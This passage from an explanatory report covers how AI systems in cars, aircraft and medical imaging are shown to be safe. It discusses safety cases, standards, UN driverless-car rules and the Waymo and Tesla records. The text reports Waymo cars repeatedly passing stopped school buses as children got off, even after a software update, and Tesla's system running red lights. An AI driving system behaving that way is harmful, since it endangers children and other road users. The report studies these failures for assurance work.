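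False alarms then become dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that one alarm in ten is genuine, that ignoring a genuine alarm leads to a crash half the time, and that stopping always removes the original danger. Ignoring every alarm would result in 5 crashes per 100 alarms. If an emergency stop on a quiet street causes a crash once in 1,000 times, obeying every alarm would reduce this to 0.1. On a busy motorway, where a stop might cause a crash once in ten times, obeying every alarm would raise it to 10.

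Milder responses help in some cases. A car can slow gradually and leave a larger gap while a second sensor confirms the alarm. A robot can hold its instruments still while a surgeon takes over, if the surgeon is watching and has time to understand what has happened. Engineers have to verify these responses as carefully as the simple controller in Simplex, and the responses are harder to verify than braking in a straight line.

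Where no response is safe, the system has to be checked earlier. Li and colleagues recommend checking AI agents before any irreversible action, and the same rule suits physical machines. A car can test its sensors and brakes before it joins a motorway with no hard shoulder, and use another road if either is in doubt. A surgical robot can require a surgeon at the controls before it makes an incision that will need closing.

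## How is the evidence combined into a case for safety?

A company preparing to release a driverless car may have simulation results, road miles without a serious crash, proofs about a braking controller and a runtime monitor. Each covers part of the risk and depends on its own assumptions. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear and railway industries have used safety cases for decades, and United Nations rules on automated driving require one.

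### A small case for pedestrian detection

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence includes test results, calculations and inspection records. An argument is the reasoning by which evidence, or a set of smaller claims, establishes a larger claim. An assumption is anything accepted without support in that reasoning.

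In an invented example, a company claims that its car will stop before hitting a pedestrian who steps into its path, in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters. The claim covers speeds of up to 36 km/h on dry streets in daylight. The company supports it with three smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| In 999 of 1,000 encounters, the car detects the pedestrian and applies the brakes within 0.3 seconds | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss | Hardly any of the test pedestrians were children |
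| The brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² or more | Conventional verification of the brake software; track tests | The tyres are worn |
| The car drives itself only on dry streets in daylight | Tests of the monitor for rain and darkness | The monitor overlooks a wet patch under trees |

With these figures, the car needs 9.25 metres to stop from 36 km/h. If all three claims are true and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, the car still hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. The argument has a gap because it relies on the unstated assumption that pedestrians always appear at least 9.25 metres away.

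The company could write this assumption down, but the case would then do little to show that the car is safe on streets with parked vans. The company would do better to add a fourth claim, that the car slows down near any spot that could hide a pedestrian. An assessor who read only the test reports would have no reason to ask for this claim, since the car passed every test.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

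AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learned components, divides the work of building a safety case into six stages. At the end of each stage, developers complete a template for part of the argument with their own claims and evidence. SMIRK's developers built their safety case this way.

Developers first describe the car, its surroundings and the detector's role, and record the safety requirements that the vehicle's hazard analysis has assigned to the detector. In the second stage, they turn those requirements into ones they can measure on a model. Some concern performance, such as missing no more than one pedestrian in 1,000, and others concern robustness, such as keeping to that rate in low sun.

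In the third stage, developers specify what the data must contain and justify their choices in terms of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For example, pictures from Arizona may be accurate but are not very relevant to a system that will be used in Glasgow in January. The developers then divide the data into one set for training, one for their own tests and one for verification. They keep the verification set from the people training the model.

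In the fourth stage, engineers train the model, record why they chose its design and settings, and test it internally. The model is then verified with the reserved data and sometimes with mathematical proof. In the last stage, engineers install the model in the car, test it with the real cameras and brakes, and check that the rest of the system can cope with the errors the model will still make. A problem at any stage can send them back to an earlier one.

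The templates make it harder to leave out a step, but the method starts from the vehicle's safety requirements. If those requirements don't include slowing down near parked vans, a team can complete all six stages properly and still have a car that hits the pedestrian 8 metres ahead. York has separate guidance for the whole system.

Aviation experience suggests that flawed requirements are a greater danger than a failure to verify software against them. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the safety work had not dealt with how likely a fault in a single sensor was or what hazards it would create.

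### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two documents for the car industry also call for a safety argument. One is UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, which applies to a whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and its behaviour without a human driver. It consists largely of lists of topics, and the safety case must address each topic or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard requires an independent assessment but doesn't prescribe particular tests or an acceptable crash rate.

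ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, is narrower and covers the AI components of road vehicles. It adds to ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with functional insufficiencies. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for each AI component, manage its data, verify it, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and monitor the component in use. The document is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs.

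For the car in the example, ISO/PAS 8800 would mainly help with the claim about the detector. UL 4600 would be more likely to prompt questions about worn tyres or who cleans the camera. Neither document supplies the figure of 999 in 1,000, so the company has to defend it.

### Learning assurance in aviation

*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) reports that EASA's "learning assurance" for trained components relies on a precise description of the conditions in which the component will work, and that developers use this description to decide what data to collect. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) describes a W-shaped process that runs alongside the usual V-shaped one and adds steps for managing data and training the model.

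The industry standard for this work is still a draft. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. When the two bodies presented the draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), they were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists 31 December 2026 as the target. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

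According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. Developers also cannot use it above assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, so it excludes any network whose failure could be catastrophic.

The same presentation describes a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, but also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a detector that misses one sign in 5,000 may meet its requirement and still be wrong about that sign.

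Someone also has to choose the threshold. Pai notes that current guidance does not explain how to derive a model's requirements from an aircraft's safety targets, and works through an example using the network that detects "No Entry" signs. The safety analysis allows missed signs to cause 4 lost warnings in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 because an average flight passes two signs. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in enough of them.

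If the system needed to detect a sign in six of the 12 images (six is an invented figure), the network could miss the sign in 12 per cent of images and still meet the target, provided that the misses were independent. But a network might miss a faded sign in all 12 images. If the network either detected a sign in all its images or missed it in all of them, the system would miss 12 per cent of signs, 600 times the permitted rate. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how often misses occur and how much they cluster on the same signs.

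Regulation is at a similar stage. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the requirements of the EU AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

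### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or an argument might not hold. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, so they make defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, their method for building safety cases.

The method allows only five kinds of step in an argument: making a vague claim precise, replacing one claim with another, splitting a claim into parts, calculating one claim from others, and introducing evidence. In general, each step should be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Any condition this depends on becomes a separate claim.

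The pedestrian case fails this test. Its three claims establish the main claim only if every pedestrian comes into view at least 9.25 metres ahead. Once that condition is written down, a reviewer can attach the defeater "a pedestrian can step out from behind a van 8 metres away". The team must then refute the defeater with evidence, change the design or openly accept the danger as a residual risk. The defeater stays in the file, so a later assessor with the same doubt can see how the team dealt with it.

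Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a test measured from the more useful claim that people draw from it. For example, a detector might miss none of 3,000 test pedestrians. That result supports the claim that it will miss fewer than one in 1,000 on the street only if the test pedestrians resemble the ones the car will meet.

They also ask whether the evidence would support a rival explanation equally well. If all 3,000 encounters took place in sunshine, a car that stopped for shadows would have passed those tests too. A few dozen tests under cloud would be more informative than another 3,000 in sunshine.

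Assessors should accept a conclusion only when they cannot think of any new information that would change their minds. Few learned components could meet this standard, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that random testing and similar methods give very low confidence in them. They recommend relying on a simpler, well-verified guard where possible. They think adding a second, different network probably makes the system safer but increases confidence much less, because nobody can assume that the two networks fail independently.

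Defeaters also depend on someone having the doubt. A team that has never thought of a pedestrian carrying a mirror will not record one.

### Putting a number on the argument

A safety case supports a judgement about how safe the system is and how confident the assessor can be in that judgement. The confidence is sometimes a percentage. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret 95 per cent confidence as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

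Several researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole argument from the confidence in its parts. For their self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities, to combine doubts about the data, the model and the tests with current conditions such as fog. The car can update the resulting score as it drives.

Combining the evidence is difficult because confidence in each claim does not determine confidence in the whole argument. Suppose an argument needs 20 claims to be true, and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 95 per cent. If at most one can be false at a time, it is zero. For real claims, the chance is somewhere between zero and 95 per cent, and the assessor rarely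 has the data to work out where.

Methods for quantifying confidence in an assurance argument often use expert opinions as inputs. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway examined a dozen of these methods and found that they could produce implausible results, sometimes after small changes to the inventors' examples.

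Still, assessors have to judge how much confidence a safety case justifies. The method of Zhao and colleagues, for example, starts from the assessor's initial confidence in the car, which has to come from something like a safety case. A numerical estimate of confidence is most defensible when the assessor shows how much it changes under different assumptions. It can help to locate the weakest claim, but it is a poor basis for approving a car that scores 95.1 per cent and rejecting one that scores 94.9 per cent.

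### The Nimrod and other criticisms

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. In it, 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open" and another 30 per cent were "unclassified". Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

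Critics of safety cases see this as a general weakness. A company writes the case because it wants approval, so it looks for evidence that its product is safe, and good writing can make thin evidence look thorough. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start from what could go wrong.

Reviewers can also challenge a safety case with defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its argument, or with a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. Either could become a formality if the reviewers report to the manager whose launch depends on the outcome. A counter-case would be more convincing if it came from a separate team with the right to run its own tests.

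An outside assessor may not be able to correct the bias. The review also criticised the Nimrod's independent adviser for failing to check the work properly. To assess a learned system, an assessor needs the training data, the failures found during development and the means to run new tests, all of which a company may regard as trade secrets. A regulator can make access to them a condition of approval. Few people understand both neural networks and safety engineering, but pre-approved templates for common arguments would leave each assessor with less original reasoning to judge.

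In conventional certification under DO-178C, as Zietsman describes it, evidence must pass review by someone other than the person who produced it, and a test report is not sufficient just because it exists. An assessor of the pedestrian case could apply this rule by picking 50 of the 3,000 encounters at random and watching the recordings. If all 50 took place in bright sunshine, the assessor would learn more from that than from the summary.

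### Reopening the case after release

A safety case describes a system and its surroundings at one point in time, and both change. UL 4600 therefore calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the case. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt and the company has to re-examine the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

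The company in the example claimed that the car reacts too late to no more than one pedestrian in 1,000. If that is true, the company should see at most about 20 late reactions in the first 20,000 encounters after release. If it records 45, the claim is almost certainly false, because chance alone would produce that many only about once in a million times. Most of these pedestrians may have been too far away to be in danger, so the company may be able to act before the first collision.

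The count has to come from a source other than the detector, such as radar or people who review a sample of the video. Other indicators can track assumptions directly, such as the share of journeys on wet roads or the braking force the car achieves.

Planned changes should also reopen the case. Zietsman explains that under DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools used in certification, a tool's approval lapses when its operating environment changes, unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must work out which parts of the old approval still hold and renew the rest. Under the same rule, a company that moved its cars to another city would have to show that its evidence still applied there.

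Revising a case automatically is riskier. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine the limits of their car's operational design domain with a program that derives new rules from simulation records. In their published example, one pair of rules covers cars travelling faster than about 57 km/h in heavy rain. If fog is measured as visibility in metres, as in their list of conditions, these rules permit driving when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and forbid it when visibility is higher. That is the wrong way round, so an engineer should review any such rule before a car uses it.

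## How is this done for driverless cars?

The safety case is at the centre of the first worldwide rules for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted them in two versions with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

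### Two rules and their legal force

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals, while the GTR is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into national law. The countries applying the UN Regulation are expected to include Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. Twelve parties voted for the GTR, including the United States, China and the European Union, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

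Both versions apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, such as a car that drives itself on a motorway and hands control back to a person at the exit. They do not cover driver assistance, where a person has to watch the road throughout.

Under the United Nations' legal notice (2026), the UN Regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the notified governments object. The UN notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Other reports gave conflicting estimates. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the start roughly one month away, while CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European association of car-parts suppliers, put it in late 2026 or early 2027. The GTR went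 into the UN's register on the day of the vote, but it binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A Chinese delegate told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft global technical regulation (GTR) and add more detailed provisions.

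### What a manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it controls risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, reports that these procedures must cover development, production, deployment and the period after deployment, and that internal and external auditors must check them periodically. Such an audit can establish, for example, that reports of near misses reach the engineers who could act on them. The manufacturer also needs evidence about the car itself, because an audit cannot establish that the car will slow down beside a parked van.

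That evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible and state the simulator's limits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. In the safety case, the manufacturer then has to argue from the results that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

The requirements describe results rather than manoeuvres. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This resembles the aim of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and by itself it would permit a car to do nothing about a crash that somebody else caused. A second requirement covers part of that gap, because the car must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The car must also obey traffic law. None of these requirements specifies how hard the car should brake for the pedestrian behind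 the van, so a car that stops and one that steers around the pedestrian could both comply.

After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities. Each car needs a recorder that stores safety data in a standard format, so investigators can read it without relying entirely on the company.

Regulators are also considering safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 already calls for. A European Commission paper for the October 2026 meeting of the UN drafting group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two simple measures on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the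 time. The time left before a collision scored 0.832, and guessing would score 0.5. However, the recordings come from a study of human drivers, and a driverless car may crash for reasons unrelated to following too closely.

### What assessors have to decide without numbers

Sidley notes that the GTR sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Numbers do appear in places. For example, a late drafting proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, confirmed a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in an annex table, but that threshold doesn't define how safe the whole car must be. In March 2026, Japan's delegate said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

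The closest thing to a threshold is the requirement that the car be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed guidance text, would leave manufacturers to explain how they define this driver and allow for national differences. They could use a reference-driver model, a comparison of behaviour or a combination of approaches, and no approach would be presumed better than the others.

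Assessors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. Suppose a company's cars have one reported crash in their first million miles. American drivers have about 1.9 per million, so an assessor who compares the two rates would call the cars nearly twice as safe. An assessor who asks for 95 per cent confidence would calculate an upper limit of about 4.7 crashes per million miles and reject the claim. The phrase "competent and careful" does not determine which of them is right. Under the UN Regulation, other countries recognise the approval, so the choice also affects them, and a manufacturer may be tempted to apply wherever assessors require the least evidence.

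Shared guidance should reduce the differences, but the UN working party does not plan to vote on it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). That is about two months after the regulation is due to take effect. The guidance also cannot add new obligations. In a paper of 30 September 2026, Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. An assessor who worked only through the assessment provisions could miss a requirement.

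Some of the wording states less, or more, than its drafters meant. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council pointed out that one paragraph could be read as requiring the car to start handing over control whenever its user asks, even if the user has just woken up. Their amendment would let the handover begin only if the system can tell that the person is available to drive. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked in reply whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

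Regulators have also started to discuss cars in which a single network does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the path. Japan's paper of 2 October 2026 on these "end-to-end" systems lists concerns including poor reproducibility, limited insight into decisions and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. Reproducibility matters more for investigating accidents than for approval. Japan proposes to identify the issues before considering changes to the rules. The drafting group's next round of amendments is due by January 2029.

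### The position in the United States

An American manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and can sell them without a government assessor first accepting a safety case. If a defect appears later, NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, can investigate and seek a recall. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal standard covered the performance of automated driving in May 2026. Federal standards must be "objective", which makes it hard to include a safety case in them, because two competent assessors who would agree on a stopping distance may still disagree about an argument.

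The American vote for the GTR does not change this. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for public comment, explains that each country that has signed the agreement is expected to start a process to adopt some or all of the text. A country that concludes it cannot do so must notify the UN forum and give the reason. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, but expects the GTR to influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

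NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on a list of possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management systems, testing methods and driverless deployment. The comment period runs for a year. A company could ignore the finished guidance without breaking a rule, though a court might ask the company to explain why it did.

In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390. The bill would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace separate state rules with a federal framework. Without such a law, American evidence about driverless cars comes mostly from what happens after they are on the road.

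### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the most extensive published record of driving without anyone at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, compares the company's crashes up to the end of January 2025 with those of human drivers. The researchers took the crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the mileage from Waymo's published figures. They matched the human figures to the same types of vehicle and road and to the places where Waymo operates.

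Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with a reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Those with a reported injury were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99), and those with an airbag deployment were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied, but for rare types there may have been too few crashes to detect a difference.

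The company is assessing its own work, and peer review does not remove that conflict of interest because reviewers cannot inspect the cars' logs. But the crash reports are public, and outsiders can repeat the calculation with other assumptions.

The human benchmark is harder to settle. People do not report every minor crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own, so researchers may raise the human figure to compensate. This correction makes little difference to a reduction as large as 96 per cent. If it had raised the human crash rate by half, removing it would still leave a reduction of 94 per cent. But with the same correction removed, a fleet that seemed 20 per cent better than people would turn out to be 20 per cent worse. Crashes that set off airbags are less likely to go unreported, and they show a similar result.

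Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating the average does not show that a car is as safe as the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes at junctions as the average, Waymo's 96 per cent reduction in those crashes would become 92 per cent, still a large advantage. For public health, though, the average is arguably the right comparison, because robotaxis replace trips by all kinds of driver.

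The record is much weaker on deaths. At the national average, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would provide little evidence about how safe it is. A claim about deaths requires 275 million miles, about five times as many. The miles also span several years of software updates and come from a few cities, so they are stronger evidence about the service Waymo ran there than about its next version in a place with snow.

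### Stopping for school buses

A crash comparison can also miss a dangerous habit that has not yet hurt anybody. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red signals flashing, and wait until the bus moves, its driver waves them on or the signals go off. Drivers coming the other way must stop too, unless a barrier or intervening space divides the road. The rule is meant to protect children who may run across without looking and may be hidden by the bus.

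NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. According to the agency, the car stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and along its other side while children were getting off. Waymo replied that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that neither the flashing lights nor the stop sign was visible from there.

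That explanation may be accurate, but a careful driver who sees children around a school bus at the kerb would stop without seeing the lights. The case also shows the danger of writing "eventually" where the law means "always". A car that halts for two seconds and then drives past the children has eventually stopped for the bus, but the law requires it to wait as long as the signals are on.

Cameras on the Austin school district's buses record vehicles that pass illegally. In November 2025 the district told Waymo it had counted 19 violations by the company's cars since the start of the school year. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at school bus pick-up and drop-off times, and the company declined.

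In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles. A software recall may not require a garage visit, and Waymo had already installed the update in its fleet in November. The district then recorded further violations. By the time the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026, the total in Austin had passed 20. The board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall.

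Waymo pointed out that none of these events had led to a collision, so none of them would appear in a table of crashes. Human drivers who pass a stopped school bus also usually do so without consequence. The most useful comparison would be violations per stopped bus encountered, which requires a count of the buses that cars did stop for.

The repeated violations also show how hard it is to confirm a repair. Replaying the 19 recordings would not cover a bus on a hill, a bus facing into low sun or a bus half hidden by a lorry. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 would take 3,000 independent encounters without a violation. A fleet that met 30 such buses a day would need 100 school days, more than half a school year. Keeping the cars away at certain hours, as the district requested, would have protected children during that time, with some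 inconvenience to Waymo's customers. Simulation and staged tests with real buses could shorten the wait if they include the conditions that caused the failures.

### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. It added that, according to a peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

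If the model is right, the car reacted far better than a person would have. NHTSA, however, is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street outside a school at that hour. The model doesn't measure this, because it assumes a human driver would have been on the same street at the same speed.

If the car had been travelling a mile or two per hour slower before it braked, it might have stopped before hitting the child. Braking equally hard over a given distance removes a fixed amount from the square of a car's speed. By Waymo's rounded figures, the car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour before impact, so that amount is 17² − 6², or 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. With the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling at just under 16 miles per hour would have stopped before it reached the child. It would also have covered slightly less ground before the brakes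 responded. Rounding makes the exact figure uncertain.

A speed rule for hidden spots might therefore have failed a car that the reaction model would pass.

### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary streets, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened a second in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included driving through red lights and entering lanes for oncoming traffic.

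The first investigation is mainly about perception, including whether the system detects when its cameras no longer provide a clear enough view. The second is closer to the school-bus case, since running a red light is wrong whether or not another car is coming. In both, the agency also has to consider whether the driver had enough warning and time to intervene.

In Europe, systems of this kind come under UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor both the surroundings and the system. An approval under this rule therefore covers the software and an attentive driver together. Approval to drive without that person would need the kind of safety case that Regulation 185 requires.

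Crash rates for supervised systems also measure the software and the driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 errors out of 100, so the car crashes once in a million miles. Without the driver, it would crash 100 times as often. Now suppose an update makes the software ten times better, and drivers who rarely see it fail start looking at their phones and catch only nine errors out of ten. The car still crashes once in a million miles, although the software has improved and the supervision has become worse.

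A manufacturer that wanted to use supervised miles as evidence for driverless operation would have to work out what would have happened without each driver intervention. Simulation can estimate this by replaying the scene without the intervention, but other road users would also have reacted to what the car did next. Some interventions prevent nothing, because cautious drivers take over from a car that was about to stop anyway.

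## How is this done for medical imaging?

An AI system that reads medical scans usually works with a person who can overrule it, as a supervised self-driving car does. A radiologist examines the same images, and other doctors then decide whether to operate, order more tests or do neither. The system is meant to improve those decisions, but developers usually test only whether its output matches a label such as "cancer" on a stored scan.

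An AI system can correctly flag a scan as suspicious without helping the patient, because its marks may direct the radiologist to the wrong tissue. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening appointment. An AI system had marked the right place on the screening images in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. It had given all 27 a raised risk score, so a test that checked only the score would have counted them all as detections, including the 11 with marks in the wrong place.

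### Where reference answers come from

A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample, is the most direct way to establish what a scan shows. But doctors take a biopsy only when they suspect disease, so if an AI scan reader flags a spot that every radiologist dismissed, there is usually no biopsy to check it against.

Researchers check the other patients' results through follow-up. If a woman with a clear mammogram still has no cancer two years later, the result was probably right. A cancer that appears after 18 months is harder to interpret, because it may not have been visible at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 37 (31.1 per cent) and none in the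 other 82. An AI system that clears those 82 has made a mistake if people want it to predict cancer, but not if they want it to find visible tumours.

A cheaper method is to extract labels from old radiology reports with software. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) points out that the radiologist may have left out a visible finding and the software may misread the wording. Developers can also ask a panel of radiologists to vote on each scan. All of these methods produce some wrong labels. If 5 per cent are wrong, a system that reads every scan correctly scores 95 per cent, while one that has learned to copy the labellers' mistakes can score 100.

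Radiologists often disagree, especially about which errors are clinically significant. For *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists sorted AI-written chest X-ray reports into risk categories and chose the same category for only 55 per cent (kappa 0.30). In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) had pairs of radiologists look for errors in 300 CT reports. They measured how similarly the two radiologists ranked the reports by number of errors, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.69 for all errors but 0.40 for clinically significant ones alone. An AI scan reader's score for clinically significant errors therefore depends partly on which radiologist scores it.

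### Repeatability and accuracy

Many scan readers also measure things, such as the width of a tumour, and doctors use the change between two scans to decide whether a treatment is working. The repeatability coefficient gives the smallest change that is unlikely to be noise. Let w be the within-patient standard deviation, which describes how much measurements of the same unchanged lesion vary. The difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation of √2 × w, and 95 per cent of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The coefficient is therefore

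1.96 × √2 × w ≈ 2.77w

In an invented example, w is 1.5 mm and the coefficient is about 4.2 mm. If a tumour measures 20 mm in March and 23 mm in June, the apparent growth may be noise, but a June measurement of 26 mm would probably mean the tumour had grown.

To estimate w, researchers have to scan each patient twice within a short time, with the patient getting off the table in between. If they ran a deterministic program twice on the same image instead, w would be zero and any change would look real. The coefficient applies only to similar conditions, and measurements may vary more if the second scan comes from another hospital's machine.

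A measurement can have a small repeatability coefficient and still be wrong. If a program adds 3 mm to every lesion measurement, it still measures growth correctly because the error cancels out. But a doctor who orders a biopsy for anything over 8 mm will order one for a 6 mm lesion, because the program reports it as 9 mm.

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, separated errors that repeat from errors that vary between answers. They showed three general-purpose AI models 153 photographs and asked each model five times per photograph how much of the image showed burned skin. The models' average errors ranged from 7.9 to 18.8 percentage points. Averaging the five answers reduced the error by at most 2.2 points, because most of it was the same each time. One model overestimated the burn in 148 of the 153 photographs.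 These errors matter because doctors use the extent of a burn to calculate how much fluid the patient needs.

A consistent error is at least easier to correct. When the researchers multiplied each model's answers by a constant, the three models' average errors came within 1.4 points of one another. They chose the constants using the same photographs, so a hospital would need to check them on its own photographs.

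Repeatability statistics can mislead. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) gave 50 difficult cases to five general-purpose models, three times each, and classified the errors in their reasoning. GPT-5's scores showed substantial agreement between runs, but it earned only 30 per cent of the marks, compared with 83 per cent for qualified radiologists. Claude Opus 4.1 earned 1 per cent, and the researchers rated its reliability as poor. Yet a model that is wrong almost every time gets almost the same score in every run. Claude's reliability figure was probably low because its scores varied so little from case to case. This statistical problem remains, although newer models have since replaced all five.

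### From stored scans to live patients

Tests on stored scans are the cheapest evidence. Developers can use thousands of cases and repeat the tests for every new version, but no doctor takes part.

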